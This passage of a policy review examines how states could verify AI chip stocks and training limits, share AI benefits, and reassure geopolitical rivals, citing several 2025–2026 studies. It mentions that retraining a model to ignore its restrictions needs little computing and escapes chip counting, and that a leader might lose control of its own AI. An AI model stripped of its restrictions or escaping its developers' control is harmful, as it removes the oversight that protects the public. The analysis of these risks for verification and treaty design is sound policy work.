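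Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owner, but had located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because it needs about ten megawatts of power and has large cooling equipment. One with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

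By a rough calculation, 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about 290 days to perform 10^27 operations, the training limit in Forethought's plan, and 10,000 would take about eight years. So among the sites that inspectors might miss, only the largest could quickly train a forbidden model from scratch. Retraining an existing model to ignore its restrictions takes far less computing, and counting chips would do almost nothing to reveal it.

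The estimate that satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest case for reassurance.

Some researchers are working on parts of that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, so that inspectors could later compare it with what the owner declared. Neither government would have to trust a processor that the other supplied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must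 be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. For now, though, this would help Washington check chips abroad, and Beijing would need a way to check chips in the United States.

### Sharing the benefits

A leader can also make peace more attractive to its rivals by sharing the benefits of AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources (such as chips), sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to use these benefits to persuade countries to join a safety treaty. It notes that sharing could appeal to the leading states too, because it might win them customers.

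In the earlier example, a rival attacks a hostile state because attacking prevents a loss of 6 and causes a loss of 4. Suppose the rival also receives benefits worth 3 from the leader, which an attack would end. Attacking would then cause a loss of 7, so the rival holds back, although it trusts the leader no more than before. But the benefits deter an attack only if the rival expects them to continue, and a leader with a decisive advantage could stop them.

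Benefits that the leader can withdraw give a rival a reason to behave well but also make it dependent. In June 2026 a single American order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's best models, and Washington can freeze a rival's share of the profits just as easily. Chips or model weights that the rival holds itself are much harder to take back, so they would reassure it most, but they would also help it to catch up or build weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that a leader may sometimes share technology without getting any in return because sharing serves its own interests. Techniques for preventing accidents plausibly qualify, since a rival's accident could harm the leader too.

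### How much reassurance is enough

Katzke and Futerman think that reassurance fails when a state's survival is at stake, because no realistic commitment could change what each side stands to gain or lose. Patell and Guest largely accept this for a rival that is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. Their main reply is that real governments are much less certain.

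In the worked example, a rival that is certain of the leader's coming advantage, and certain that an attack would work, should attack if it sees more than a 4 per cent chance that the leader would trample it. If it thinks the advantage only 30 per cent likely, the threshold rises to about 13 per cent. If it also gives an attack only a 40 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, the original figure. Measures that lowered the rival's estimate of being trampled from 50 to 30 per cent would therefore dissuade it only if it had both doubts. Reassurance would not have to last for ever if the rival expected to catch up in a few years.

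Some measures could cause the alarm they are meant to prevent. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close. Suppose the rules lowered Beijing's distrust from 50 to 30 per cent but doubled its estimate of the chance of a decisive US advantage from 30 to 60 per cent. An attack would then save it 7.2, up from 6 before the announcement. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because a rival would be more likely to infer that the United States had a useful new weapon than that it was about to dominate the world. Washington could reduce the risk by making reforms early and applying them to all weapons, so that they revealed nothing about AI.

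Reassuring rivals also conflicts with protecting data centres. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a leader could reassure its rivals by leaving its data centres open to attack, but not while making them as safe as possible. Mazarr wants both restraint and hidden, dispersed facilities, and a rival might notice only that the facilities are hidden. Restraint also does not address the possibility that a leader loses control of its own AI, an outcome IAPS considers as bad for China as American dominance.

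Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, because foreign observers can nearly always find a word or action that confirms their suspicions. He therefore expects American reassurance to work better on other countries than on China, at least in the near term.
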